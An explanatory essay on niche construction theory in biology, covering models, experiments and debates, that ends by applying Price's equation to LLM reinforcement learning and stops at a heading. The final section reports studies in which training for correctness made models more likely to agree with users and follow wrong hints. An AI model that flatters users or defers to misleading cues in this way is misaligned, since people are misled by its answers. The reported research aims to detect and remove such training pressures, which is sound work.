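# Niche construction theory and AI systems that reshape their own environments

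## What niche construction is

Niche construction is the process by which organisms change or choose their surroundings in ways that alter the natural selection acting on themselves or on other organisms. In natural selection, inherited variants that survive and reproduce better in a given environment become more common over the generations. A selection pressure is any feature of the environment that favours some variants over others. Niche construction theory, which took shape in the 1980s, deals with the selection pressures that organisms themselves have produced.

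The beaver is the standard example. A beaver fells trees and dams a stream. Water backs up into a pond, silt settles on the bottom, trees in the flooded ground die, and still-water species replace stream species. Beavers then live in conditions that they or their ancestors made. *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) describes the dam as changing selection on many beaver traits, from social behaviour to vulnerability to disease. The genes behind these traits may be unrelated to those behind dam building.

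In niche construction theory, a population's niche is the sum of all the selection pressures it faces, so constructing a niche means changing what selection favours. Ecologists commonly use "niche" for the conditions under which a population can grow. In *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, Fromhage and Houston (2022) warn readers not to overlook this difference.

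### From Waddington to Odling-Smee

Naturalists knew long ago that organisms change their surroundings. Charles Darwin wrote about coral reefs and, in 1881, published a book about earthworms and the soil they turn over. In 1959 the British developmental biologist Conrad Waddington argued that animals choose to live in only some of the conditions available to them, so their behaviour helps to determine which selection pressures they face and how strong those pressures are. Waddington called this the "exploitive system", according to *The niche construction perspective*, a web guide to the theory.

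The Harvard biologist Richard Lewontin made the idea widely known in the 1980s. *Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (Levins and Lewontin, 1985) objects to the view that the environment sets a problem and the organism evolves to solve it, because nobody can describe the problem without describing the organism. When ecologists describe a bird's niche, they list what the bird eats, where it nests and how it forages, so it is hard to see how the niche could have existed before the bird. Stones at the foot of a tree are part of the environment of a thrush that breaks snail shells on them, but not of a woodpecker on the same tree.

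Many biologists read Lewontin's essays as criticism of adaptationism, the habit of explaining each trait separately as a product of selection, and saw no research programme in them. John Odling-Smee, at Oxford, developed one from 1988, when he coined the term "niche construction", argued that niche construction was an evolutionary process in its own right, and introduced the idea of ecological inheritance. He then worked with Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman to model the process mathematically and catalogue cases of it. Their 2003 book, *Niche Construction*, ranks it second only to natural selection among evolutionary processes, but other biologists still dispute that ranking.

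### Lewontin's equations

Lewontin put the disagreement into two pairs of differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time. The first pair was his account of the conventional view:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E)

*O* is the state of the organism and *E* is the state of its environment. The organism evolves at the rate dO/dt, and the environment changes at the rate dE/dt. The function *f* gives dO/dt, which depends on both the organism and the environment because different species respond differently to the same conditions. The function *g* gives dE/dt, which here depends on the environment alone. One could therefore calculate the environment's whole future without considering the organisms, and then calculate how they evolve in it.

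His replacement differs by one letter:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(O, E)

When *g* includes *O*, that shortcut no longer works. The environment's future depends on what the organisms do, which depends on how they have evolved, which depends on the environment, so the equations have to be solved together. Biologists already had equations of this form for predators and prey, where each species is part of the other's environment. Levins and Lewontin regarded the coupled pair as the minimum structure of a correct theory.

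Levins and Lewontin argue that an organism influences its own evolution because it helps create the conditions under which selection acts on it. Their example is the sea lion, which descends from a land carnivore. At first, the water was a marginal habitat for its ancestors, and swimming mattered little to their survival. A slight change in the animals let them devote more of their effort to living there. Swimming then mattered more to their survival, which strengthened selection on the shape of their limbs. Each step in their evolution made their environment more aquatic, even if the sea itself did not change.

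Tanaka, Godfrey-Smith and Kerr (2021), who built a fuller model on the equations, call them a mathematical heuristic. Lewontin left *f* and *g* unspecified, so the equations predict nothing until someone defines them for a particular case. Fromhage and Houston object that the first pair misdescribes standard evolutionary theory, since biologists from Darwin onwards knew that organisms influence the environment that selects them. That seems fair as history, but the two pairs still clearly distinguish a system with feedback from one without it.

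### Kinds of niche construction

The definition is deliberately broad, and its proponents divide the cases along a few lines.

Niche construction theory concerns the relation between an organism and its surroundings, which the organism can change by altering a place or by moving to another one. Biologists call the first perturbational niche construction. Leaf-cutter ants do this on a very large scale. Odling-Smee and colleagues describe an *Atta sexdens* nest with about a thousand chambers, from which the ants had carried out some 40,000 kilograms of soil. Moving to another place is called relocational niche construction. *Anolis* lizards, for example, look for a warmer spot when theirs is too cold. Svensson notes in *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* that this behavior partly counteracts selection for improved thermal physiology.

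An organism can also start a new change in its environment (inceptive niche construction) or work against one already under way (counteractive niche construction). British tits gained a new food, for example, when they learned to open the foil tops of milk bottles. Many species of bees and wasps counteract changes in temperature by working their muscles to warm the nest in cold weather and placing droplets of water on it in hot weather, which cool it as they evaporate. Counteractive construction tends to keep selection as it was, because it shields the animals from a change in conditions that would otherwise have favoured different traits.

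An organism's effect on its surroundings counts as niche construction whether or not the organism benefits. A beaver's pond makes the area more hospitable to beavers. White pines in New England, however, cast such dense shade that their own seedlings cannot grow beneath them, and hardwoods take over the ground.

### Ecological inheritance

A change to the environment has to last or recur to affect evolution. Much of what organisms do causes no such change. Other creatures eat their waste, or wind and water scatter it, so the next generation starts in roughly the same conditions as the last.

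Spiders' webs show how a short-lived change to the environment can still affect evolution. A web may not survive the day, but the spider inherits the genes for web building and makes another, so there is almost always a web around it. Over many generations, the web's constant presence can act as a selection pressure. Some *Cyclosa* spiders build dummy spiders in their webs, probably to divert the birds that hunt them, a habit that makes sense only for an animal that already sits on a web. Even so, *Niche Construction* (Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman, 1996), a journal article that preceded the book, does not count webs as ecological inheritance, because young spiders inherit genes from their parents but not the web.

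Ecological inheritance occurs when descendants live in surroundings that earlier organisms have modified, and those surroundings continue to shape selection. In the simplest case, it spans two generations. A cuckoo lays her egg in another species' nest, and so chooses the selective environment her chick hatches into. That environment has apparently favoured chicks that hatch early and push the host's eggs out of the nest. Ecological inheritance can also build up over many generations. Earthworms burrow, drag organic matter down and mix it with mineral soil, and worms alive today live in soil changed by countless earlier worms. Fogarty (2024) explains in the encyclopedia entry *Niche Construction* that earthworms dry out easily and have an essentially aquatic physiology, and that the moist, mucus-lined soil they create lets them live on land.

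Lewontin's second equation can express the difference between the web and the soil. Suppose, purely for illustration, that organisms build up some feature of the environment at a rate *aO* and that the feature decays at a rate *bE*:

dE/dt = aO − bE

If the organisms stop building, the effect of their past work halves every 0.69/*b* units of time. Webs decay quickly (large *b*), so the environment reflects only what the spiders have done recently. The changes worms make to soil fade slowly (small *b*) and build up over many generations, so selection on today's worms depends partly on what worms did long ago.

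One consequence is a delay between the evolution of one trait and its effect on another. The 1996 article describes a hypothetical case in which one gene influences how earthworms process soil and another affects a trait sensitive to soil, such as how much mucus the worm secretes. As a variant of the first gene spreads, the soil changes slowly, and selection on the mucus gene shifts only after many generations. If selection on the first gene then weakened or reversed, the mucus trait should keep evolving in the same direction for some time, because the soil would still be altered.

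### The extended phenotype and ecosystem engineering

In 1982 Richard Dawkins described structures such as the beaver's dam as extended phenotypes, adaptations that lie outside the body of the animal whose genes produce them. On this account, gene variants that lead to better dams spread because beavers with better dams leave more offspring. Niche construction theorists accept this, but add that the dam also changes selection on other genes for as long as the dam, lake and lodge persist, which is often longer than the builders live.

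The larger difference is that an extended phenotype must be an adaptation with a genetic basis, whereas niche construction may be an accident or a learned habit. Small snails in Israel's Negev desert eat lichens that grow under the surface of limestone, swallowing rock to reach them and excreting material that becomes soil. Odling-Smee and colleagues cite an estimate that the snails weather 0.7 to 1.1 metric tons of rock per hectare per year, enough to affect the whole desert ecosystem. The snails' feeding does not appear to have evolved to make soil, so Dawkins's term does not cover this effect. The term does not cover human farming either, because people learn it from one another. Yet Laland and colleagues report that many human populations, by growing and eating starchy food, have created selection for extra copies of a gene for salivary amylase, an enzyme that digests starch.

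In the 1990s, the ecologist Clive Jones and colleagues introduced the term "ecosystem engineering" for the way organisms modify their physical surroundings and thereby control flows of energy or resources. For example, microbes in the Negev bind the soil into a crust that cuts the absorption of rainwater by about 30 per cent. The runoff collects in pits that porcupines have dug, and windblown seeds germinate there. An ecologist can establish all of this without measuring natural selection. The 2003 book treats ecosystem engineering and niche construction as essentially the same activity, but *The niche construction perspective* separates them. On its account, evidence of engineering is not enough to show niche construction, though organisms whose engineering has lasting effects are good candidates.

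### The three-part test

This definition is so wide that almost any organism qualifies as a niche constructor, since everything an organism does changes its environment to some degree. *Under niche construction* (Matthews et al., 2014) therefore proposes three criteria that researchers can check separately. The constructor is the organism that changes the environment, and the recipient is the organism that then lives under the changed selection pressures. The recipient may be the constructor itself, its descendants or another species.

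1. The constructor significantly modifies environmental conditions.
2. The modification influences selection pressures on a recipient.
3. The recipient population evolves in response, and the modification is the cause.

Meeting the first two criteria is enough for niche construction. Meeting the third criterion shows that the construction affected evolution. "Significantly" leaves room for judgement, and Laland and colleagues suggest that researchers consider the first two criteria together by asking whether the modification is large and lasting enough to plausibly affect selection.

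The third criterion is much harder to meet. The tits gained a new food, which may have favoured birds with different digestive enzymes or a greater capacity to learn, but the evolutionary consequences are unknown. Laland and colleagues concede that, for many of the nests and burrows in the 2003 book, researchers have yet to show that the building affected the evolution of the builder or of any other species. A convincing case needs evidence that the recipients changed and that they would not have changed in the same way had the constructor left the environment alone.

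### Terms from machine learning

Putting the same test to an AI system requires some idea of what in the system can change, and what changes it.

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers set these with a training procedure rather than by hand. The procedure repeatedly runs the model, scores its outputs and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the score. The training signal is the data, labels, ratings or rewards that determine the adjustments. For a spam filter, it might consist of messages people have marked as spam or legitimate. For a chatbot, it may include people's ratings of its answers.

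Reinforcement learning is training by reward. The model, which researchers call an agent in this setting, takes an action, the situation changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the parameters to make actions that lead to high reward more likely. An agent that learns by trial and error gathers part of its own training data, because it observes the consequences of only the actions it tries.

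Many models' parameters stay fixed after deployment (release for use), although their answers vary with what users type. The parameters change when developers retrain the model, which may use data collected during deployment. For instance, a video recommender may learn from clicks on videos that an earlier version of it showed to viewers. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs change the inputs it later receives or learns from.

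Oversight conditions are the tests, monitors, logs and human judgements that people use to check a system and decide whether to correct it. They can overlap with the training signal, as when developers train a model on answers that reviewers flagged. But a failed safety test may change none of the model's parameters and still lead developers to retrain the model, restrict its use or withdraw it.

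## Models, experiments and field data from biology

In the earthworm example, one gene slowly changes the soil, and selection on another gene changes after a delay. The delay depends on how quickly the soil responds, how much the soil matters to the worms and how many worms carry the soil-changing gene. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman modeled such quantities mathematically in *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction* (1996). In *Evolutionary consequences of niche construction and their implications for ecology* (1999), they extended the model to resources that also renew themselves or run down for reasons other than niche construction.

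### The two-locus model

A locus is a gene's place on a chromosome, and alleles are the variants of the gene that can occupy it. The model has two loci. An allele at the first locus makes its carriers modify their environment, which changes the amount of a resource. The alleles *A* and *a* at the second locus affect how well an individual does when the resource is plentiful or scarce.

Let *x* be the frequency of the constructing allele and *R* the amount of the resource, both on a scale from 0 to 1. When constructors add to the resource, its amount in generation *t* is

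R(t) = k₁R(t−1) + k₂x(t) + k₃

Here k₁ is the fraction of the last generation's resource that survives, k₂ is what the constructors add if everyone carries the allele, and k₃ is renewal from elsewhere. Some organisms use a resource up instead, and then

R(t) = k₁R(t−1)(1 − cx(t)) + k₃

where *c* measures how heavily they draw on it. The 1996 version is simpler: *R* depends only on how common the constructing allele has been over the last *n* generations.

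Each individual has two copies of the second gene, so it is *AA*, *Aa* or *aa*. One part of its fitness, roughly its expected success in surviving and reproducing, depends on the resource, and the rest of the environment fixes the other part. The part that depends on the resource is εR for *AA*, ε√(R(1 − R)) for *Aa* and ε(1 − R) for *aa*, where ε sets how much the resource matters. If ε is positive and nothing else distinguishes the three genotypes, selection favours *A* when *R* is above 0.5 and *a* when *R* is below it. The modellers chose these functions to produce such a switch, and they set the threshold at 0.5 for convenience rather than measuring it.

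Earlier models of genes and culture left out *R* and let selection on *A* depend directly on *x*. *Cultural niche construction and human evolution* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 2001) describes a case where this fails. Kwa-speaking farmers in West Africa clear rainforest to grow yams. Water collects in the clearings, and malaria-carrying mosquitoes breed in it. This strengthens selection for the sickle-cell allele, because having one copy protects against malaria. But the amount of standing water also depends on rainfall, so the number of yam farmers does not by itself determine the strength of selection.

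### A toy example of lags and momentum

The following numbers are a toy example and describe no real species. Suppose the resource loses 10 per cent of its amount each generation and gains 0.1 while constructors are present. If everyone constructs and there is no other renewal, then

R(t) = 0.9R(t−1) + 0.1

The resource starts at 0 and rises to 0.1 after one generation, then to 0.19, 0.27, 0.34, 0.41 and 0.47. In generation 7 it reaches 0.52, and selection on the second trait reverses. For the first six generations, *A* declines even though the constructors are improving the environment for it.

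The trait itself takes longer to recover. If selection in each generation shifts the log of the ratio of *A* to *a* in proportion to R − 0.5, the gains from generation 7 onwards do not offset the earlier losses until generation 14. A biologist who sampled the population in generation 10 would find *A* rarer than at the start and might well conclude that construction had harmed it.

If the constructors vanish when the resource is at 1, it falls by 10% each generation, reaching 0.53 after six generations and 0.48 after seven. Selection keeps favouring *A* until the seventh generation. Laland and his co-authors call the delayed response evolutionary inertia and the continued response momentum.

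Both depend on how many individuals construct. Under this rule the resource settles at the same value as *x*, so selection never reverses if half the population or fewer construct. If a steady 60 per cent construct, selection reverses in generation 18.

### How harmful variants can spread

Construction can also rescue a variant that selection would otherwise remove. In one case that Laland and colleagues analyse, the rest of the environment favours *A*, and organisms deplete the resource (k₁ = 0.9, k₃ = 0.1, c = 0.5, ε = 0.3). If nobody depletes it, *R* settles at 1. If everybody does, it settles at 0.18. Putting those values into the fitness formulas gives:

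| Genotype | Fitness from the rest of the environment | Total fitness, nobody depletes (R = 1) | Total fitness, everybody depletes (R = 0.18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AA* | 1.1 | 1.400 | 1.155 |
| *Aa* | 1.0 | 1.000 | 1.116 |
| *aa* | 0.9 | 0.900 | 1.145 |

While the resource is full, *A* takes over from any starting frequency. Once the whole population depletes it, individuals with one copy of each allele do worst, which favours whichever allele is already common. If *a* then makes up more than about 57 per cent of the copies, it goes to fixation (replaces *A* completely), even though the rest of the environment selects against it throughout.

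A different value of ε preserves both alleles. Suppose a plentiful resource hurts *A* (ε = −0.3) and *R* is 0.9. The fitnesses are then 0.83 for *AA*, 0.91 for *Aa* and 0.87 for *aa*. Individuals with one copy of each allele are fittest, so the population keeps both, whereas outside selection alone would have left only *A*. Laland and colleagues found that even construction with a weak effect on the resource could change outcomes significantly.

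People also construct niches through habits they learn from one another, and the 2001 article replaces the constructing allele with such a habit. Lags are then usually shorter, because a habit can spread faster than a gene. If children with only one parent who has the habit tend to adopt it, this bias can spread it through the whole population even when natural selection works against it. With a very weak bias against the habit, *A* first rises, because the habit is still common enough to keep *R* above 0.5, and then falls as the habit dies out.

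These results show what can happen. How long a lag lasts in worms or beavers, or whether a harmful allele survives in them, depends on decay rates and the strength of selection, which biologists have to measure in each species.

### When a costly constructing trait spreads

The toy example assumed that constructors were present. But building a dam takes time and energy, and a beaver that lives on the pond without building saves both. A model therefore also has to explain why builders persist.

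Krakauer, Page and Erwin (2009), in *Diversity, Dilemmas, and Monopolies of Niche Construction*, consider organisms that can put effort into construction or reproduction. If everyone shares the improved environment, a type that leaves construction to others can put more effort into reproduction and displaces the constructors. Constructors can persist if they monopolise what they make, for instance by living closest to it.

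The benefit may also arrive after the constructor has died. Lehmann (2007), in *The Adaptive Dynamics of Niche Constructing Traits in Spatially Subdivided Populations*, asks when effects on later generations can influence selection. They can't in a population that mixes freely, because a variant spreads there if its carriers leave more offspring than their rivals, whatever it later does to the environment and even if it eventually drives the population extinct.

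If offspring tend to stay near their birthplace, the individuals who inherit a modified place are often relatives of whoever modified it. Lehmann expresses the direction of selection on the constructing trait as

S = ∂w/∂z• + Σₜ Σₖ (∂w/∂zₖ,ₜ) Qₖ,ₜ

The first term is the effect of an individual's construction on its own fitness, *w*, and is negative if construction harms the constructor. The double sum covers every place *k* and every generation *t*, starting with the constructor's own. It multiplies the effect on the individuals living there by *Q*, the probability that they carry the same constructing gene. Construction spreads if *S* is positive.

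In an example with invented numbers, construction reduces its maker's surviving offspring by 0.1. The modified place adds 0.045 surviving offspring in the next generation, and this benefit shrinks by 10 per cent each generation, so it totals 0.45 offspring over all later generations. Under the formula, the trait spreads only if more than 22 per cent of the total benefit (0.1 divided by 0.45) goes to carriers of the gene. A mud bank that lasts for centuries therefore does not help the dam-building gene spread if unrelated animals end up with it. Mixing a population weakens this connection between constructor and beneficiary, and researchers who shuffle machine learners between environments rely on the same principle.

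A constructing gene can also hitchhike, spreading because its carriers tend to have another gene that selection favours. Silver and Di Paolo (2006), in *Spatial effects favour the evolution of niche construction*, simulated the two-locus model with individuals distributed in space. Where constructors happen to cluster, they raise the local resource. Allele *A* does well there, so copies of *A* end up mostly in individuals that also have the constructing allele, and as *A* spreads, the constructing allele spreads with it. The constructing allele reached fixation this way across a broad range of conditions.

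The result depends on spatial structure. In the well-mixed cultural model of 2001, everyone experienced the same resource, so *A* did equally well in constructors and non-constructors. Any association between the constructing habit and *A* broke down within a few generations and rarely changed the habit's frequency much.

Scheiner and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of habitat construction with and without phenotypic plasticity*, found that habitat construction does not always evolve, even when it improves an organism's fit to its habitat, and that selection may act against it. The outcome depended on the advantages and disadvantages of construction and on the order of events in the organism's life.

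### Experiments with microbes

Bacteria and yeast reproduce fast enough for researchers to observe some of this directly. Laland and colleagues cite two experiments published in 2014. In one, Benjamin Callahan, Tadashi Fukami and Daniel Fisher let several populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* adapt to a new laboratory environment. Strains that modified the environment to their own competitive advantage appeared within about 100 generations and were everywhere after about 400. Most of the effect came from the evolved strains doing badly in environments their ancestors had modified. These strains evolved even though the experimenters often reset the environment and left the populations little spatial structure, conditions that should make niche construction harder to evolve according to Lehmann's model.

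In the other experiment, Claudia Buser and colleagues studied brewer's yeast and fruit flies. Yeast strains differed in how they changed the fruit they grew on and in how strongly they attracted flies. Flies carried the more attractive strains to new places more often, and flies that lived with those strains laid more eggs. This is good evidence that a change to the fruit affects the success of both species, but the experiment did not follow either species as it evolved in response.

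*Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of measurements, on bacteria that nobody had thought of as constructors. The team studied five beneficial mutations that arose early in a long-running evolution experiment with *Escherichia coli*. Microbiologists usually assume that such a mutation gives its carriers a fixed advantage, however common they are. The researchers built strains with one or two of the mutations, labelled them with red or yellow fluorescent proteins and grew them together in pairs. Each strain started at about 1, 20, 80 or 99 per cent of the mixture. Every 24 hours, the researchers moved a hundredth of the cells into fresh glucose medium, and counted both strains over two such cycles.

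The mutant's advantage depended on its share of the mixture in about 80 per cent of the pairs. In about 75 per cent it shrank as the mutant became more common, and in two pairs it grew. Pairs that included a double mutant showed this dependence most often (27 of 30).

Part of the explanation is simply that the sugar runs out. If a faster-growing strain is rare, its slower rival sets the pace at which the glucose disappears, and the fast strain has a long time in which to pull ahead. If the fast strain is common, it uses up the glucose sooner and cuts its own lead short. In one competition against the ancestor, growth began to slow after about seven hours when the mutant dominated and after about eight when the ancestor did. In the team's simplest model, the mutant's gain over a cycle is

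s = T(r_mut − r_anc)

where the two *r*'s are the growth rates of mutant and ancestor and *T* is the time until the glucose is gone. *T* is inversely proportional to the growth rate of whichever strain is in the majority. Suppose the culture grows a hundredfold each day and the mutant grows 10 per cent faster than the ancestor. The formula then gives a daily gain of 0.46 when the mutant is rare and 0.42 when it is common, measured as the change in the logarithm of the ratio between the strains.

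Running out of glucose can shrink an advantage but cannot reverse it. In two of the pairs the advantage did reverse, so Ascensao and colleagues conclude that some other interaction must be at work there. They also saw effects of the mixture in the first hours of growth, long before the glucose ran low.

The study convincingly meets the first two criteria of the three-part test, because the bacteria alter their medium and the alteration changes which strain does better. The evidence on the third criterion comes from a simulation, in which the measured effects typically added hundreds of generations to the time a mutant needed to take over. Very little ecological inheritance occurs, since the daily transfer replaces nearly all the medium. The feedback still affects selection because the bacteria deplete the glucose again after each transfer, much as spiders rebuild their webs.

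### Selection in the wild

Biologists can rarely remove a constructor in the field to measure its effect, but they have thousands of estimates of how selection acts on traits such as body size or flowering time. A selection gradient measures how strongly fitness rises or falls with one trait, after removing the effects of related traits. Clark, Deffner and colleagues (2020) used published gradients in *Niche Construction Affects the Variability and Strength of Natural Selection* to test a prediction about counteractive construction. Nests, burrows and well-chosen resting places keep conditions steady, so selection from them should be weaker, and vary less across years and places, than selection from weather or other conditions that organisms do not control.

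They compiled 1,230 gradients from 34 studies of 31 species. Two researchers who had not previously published on the question classified the source of selection behind each group of gradients, without seeing the values. The two agreed almost perfectly, with a score of 0.91 for the data on variation over time and 0.95 for variation over space, where 1 is complete agreement. They classed 640 gradients as responses to sources that organisms had not constructed, 471 as mixed and 119 as responses to constructed sources. The 119 came from only five studies, each of a different species.

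The clearest result was that selection varied less between years when its source was wholly or partly constructed. The 99 per cent credible intervals for the two groups did not overlap. (A 99 per cent credible interval is the range that, under the statistical model, contains the true value with 99 per cent probability.) The difference remained when the team counted only physical structures such as nests, and it held whether the builder was the species under selection or another species. The team also deliberately misclassified a random tenth of the data in each of 1,000 runs, and in 98.3 per cent of them the 95 per cent intervals still did not overlap.

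The evidence on variation between places was weaker. The difference was in the same direction overall but reversed when the researchers used only studies that had measured both kinds of source. The spatial data set had only 257 gradients, compared with 1,045 in the temporal data set. When the researchers cut the temporal data to the same size, the temporal difference disappeared in 28 per cent of the trials.

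Selection was also weaker from constructed sources than from unconstructed ones, by an amount Clark and colleagues call modest but consistent. Estimates for purely constructed sources were well below those for unconstructed sources, but estimates for constructed and mixed sources combined partly overlapped with the unconstructed estimates.

The reliability of the analysis depends on the five studies. To have enough data, the team combined constructed and mixed sources in its main comparisons. For change over time, the purely constructed group consists of 48 gradients from three studies. The classification also relies mostly on what the original researchers believed was driving selection, so both coders could be wrong even if they agreed perfectly. Clark and colleagues reasonably call the analysis provisional and ask for experiments designed for the purpose.

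The finding also covers only part of the theory. Under the same set of predictions, organisms that change their environment in a new way should often strengthen selection, but the team found only eight gradients of that kind, too few to analyse. A gradient measures selection, not the evolution that may follow it, so the data bear on the second criterion of the three-part test but not the third.

### The dispute over the theory

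Kevin Laland and John Odling-Smee, who helped to found the theory, co-wrote that analysis, which responds to sceptics who doubted that environments made by organisms affect selection any differently from other environments. *The Niche Construction Perspective: A Critical Appraisal* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest statement of the sceptics' case. The article is an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents write a paper together and set out where they disagree. Laland argued for the theory, and Thomas Scott-Phillips, David Shuker, Thomas Dickins and Stuart West argued against it. All five accept that organisms change their environments and that this affects evolution.

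Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an evolutionary process. Sceptics define evolution as change in the frequency of genes in a population, caused by four processes: natural selection, mutation, migration and genetic drift, which is random change in gene frequencies. They argue that a beaver's pond alters which genes selection favours, just as a change in the climate would, so niche construction is a cause of selection and listing it beside selection is a category error. Laland defines an evolutionary process more widely, as anything that systematically biases the direction or rate of evolution. He thinks niche construction deserves separate treatment because, unlike a drought, it is guided by information that animals have inherited or learned, and the amount of it rises and falls with their population.

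Fogarty and Wade (2022), in *Niche construction in quantitative traits*, give advocates of niche construction theory a further argument, that construction can change the pace of evolution without first changing selection. In their model, the strength of selection on each trait stays constant, and one trait creates a resource that affects the development of another. The response to selection still changes, often considerably, because each individual's genes now influence the traits of everyone who uses the resource, including later generations. A sceptic could answer that geneticists already had a theory of how one individual's genes affect another's traits, and Fogarty and Wade present their model as an extension of that theory.

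The sceptics also object that the definition is too broad, since it covers the layer of warm air around a mammal and the chemicals that seep from its corpse. If niche construction is everything an organism does to its surroundings, they argue, biologists have studied it since Darwin, and its proponents cannot also call it neglected. Laland replies that earlier research was piecemeal and that apparently trivial effects, like those of the rock-eating snails, can turn out to be large. He adds that researchers should use the concept where it helps, so hoof prints are worth treating as niche construction only if they build up and affect selection on later animals. That reply is sensible, but it relies mainly on the second and third criteria of the three-part test to decide when the concept is useful.

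Despite their rhetoric, both sides agree that the theory makes no prediction that standard evolutionary theory could not make in principle. Laland argues in its defence that biologists could have derived many useful ideas from older theory but didn't, and he offers the models of time lags and momentum as examples. The sceptics answer that anyone who picks an unstudied topic and builds a model will find something new. Clark and colleagues made a prediction and then tested it, as the sceptics had asked, but their result does not settle the dispute. Standard theory can easily accommodate it, since an animal in an insulated nest is less exposed to the weather.

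The sceptics have the stronger argument about the word "process", at least on the usual definition of evolution, and Laland has the stronger argument about usefulness. The dispute over the word matters little to somebody who wants to know whether a particular feedback exists, because both sides would look for the same evidence.

### Lactose tolerance

The 2014 collaborators examined adult lactose tolerance more closely than any other example. Human babies can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but most people lose much of this ability as they grow up. Some keep it because they carry an allele that keeps their bodies producing lactase, the enzyme that digests lactose. These alleles are common in populations with a long history of dairy farming and rare in most others.

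The sceptics say that dairying added milk to the adult diet, people who could digest it left more children, and the alleles for digesting it spread by natural selection. Laland accepts every step but calls the account impoverished because it treats dairying as a background condition. People learned dairying from one another rather than inheriting a gene for it. This custom created the selection for digesting milk, and the custom and the gene then influenced each other.

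Some researchers had held that the alleles spread before dairying began. Laland also credits researchers sympathetic to niche construction and to the joint evolution of genes and culture with helping to establish that dairying came first. The sceptics see this as one hypothesis replacing another within standard theory, which can explain either order of events.

Lactase persistence looks like an unusually complete case by the three-part test. People changed their diet, the change favoured certain alleles, and the alleles spread. Later evidence complicates the second step. Richard Evershed and colleagues, in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022), mapped milk use over 9,000 years using about 7,000 fat residues in pottery from more than 550 archaeological sites, and compared the map with ancient DNA. Europeans used milk widely from the Neolithic onwards,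 yet the main European allele was not common until around 1000 BC, nearly 4,000 years after it first appears in the DNA record. Differences in milk use between places and periods explained its spread no better than the assumption that selection had been the same everywhere.

Evershed and colleagues also looked at about 500,000 living people in the UK Biobank, a medical database. Those without the allele drank nearly as much milk as those with it. Carriers were not consistently healthier or more fertile, so any advantage the allele once gave is hard to see in well-fed people today.

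The team therefore proposed that people who could not digest lactose drank milk anyway, usually with some discomfort. In a famine, or where infections were common, the resulting diarrhoea could kill them. Indirect measures of those conditions, such as population swings and settlement density, predicted the allele's spread better than the amount of milk people used. These measures are rough and cannot show what any individual died of.

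If this is right, dairying was necessary for the selection, but the strength of the selection came from hunger and disease among people who already drank milk. Some of that may count as niche construction too, since people build dense settlements and infections spread more easily in them. Researchers who find a correlation between a constructed environment and a genetic change can therefore identify the right constructor but misunderstand how the selection worked, for example by assuming that milk drinkers had an advantage simply because they ate better.

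## How the idea carries over to trained AI systems

Alleles for digesting milk spread because their carriers had more children. Trained models don't reproduce, so niche construction theory can apply to them only if selection can happen without reproduction. An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 shows that it can.

### Selection without reproduction

Price's equation describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) during reinforcement learning. The population is the set of all prompt-answer pairs, weighted by how likely each pair is. Each training step makes some pairs more likely and others less likely. This changes the make-up of the population just as unequal numbers of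 offspring would, even though the pairs do not breed.

Let *s* measure a trait in a pair, for example 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it does not, and let *T* be the average of *s*. Let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies a pair's probability. Then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive when answers with the trait tend to gain probability. Probabilities still add up to one after the step, so the multipliers average 1 and E[ωs] − E[s] equals the covariance of ω and *s*. The last term covers changes in the score of a given pair. It is zero for any trait that a reader could score from the text, such as flattery, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. The term can matter for traits that researchers measure inside the model, because training may change how the model represents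 them.

Suppose a model agrees with the user's suggestion in 20 per cent of its answers, 80 per cent of those answers are correct, and half of all its answers are correct. A training step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.1 and of every wrong answer by 0.9. Agreement rises to 21.2 per cent, although the reward depended only on correctness. Soubki and colleagues call this effect trait hitchhiking. A niche-constructing gene spread similarly in simulations because its carriers also had a gene that selection favoured.

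They tested the equation on a small language model practising multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt contained a hint about the answer, and the training procedure compared eight answers to each question and made the better ones more likely. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. The team varied the accuracy of the hints from 10 to 90 per cent, did three runs at each level, and measured how much wrong hints swayed the model. By the end of training, wrong hints had a near-zero effect if the training hints had been right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or if there had been none. The model ended up following almost every wrong hint in one of the three runs at 50 per cent, two of the three at 75 per cent, and two of the three at 90 per cent. The equation's estimates were within 0.016 of the measured changes.

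"Hitchhiking" may be the wrong word for some of these runs. When 90 per cent of hints are right, following them is a good way to get the right answer, so the reward reinforced hint-following fairly directly. The experiment still shows that the same reward function can favour a behaviour in one environment and not in another. The experimenters chose those environments, so the model was not constructing its own niche.

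The equation is true by algebra, so the close match mainly confirms that the team sampled enough answers. As Soubki and colleagues acknowledge, the equation accounts for changes but does not forecast them, because ω is known only after a training step.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a forecast. Its developers used the replicator equation, in which a variant spreads at a rate that depends on how common it is and on its advantage over the average. They measured both before reinforcement learning began and fitted one learning constant on a single run. The predicted gains in reward correlated with the actual gains at 0.79 across 318 runs. With the same constant, they could also predict whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Applied to the reward itself, the equation is

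dR/dt = κησ

where *R* is the average reward, κη is the learning constant and σ is the spread of rewards within a group of answers. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, selection has nothing to work on.

Neither calculation identifies what in the training favours a trait. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantitatively describing the training pressures that favour a trait. The researchers checked it on several training pipelines and models. They want to find the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can remove the cause. Researchers could use measurements of this kind to look for any pressures that a model's own earlier behaviour had helped to create.

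### What corresponds to what

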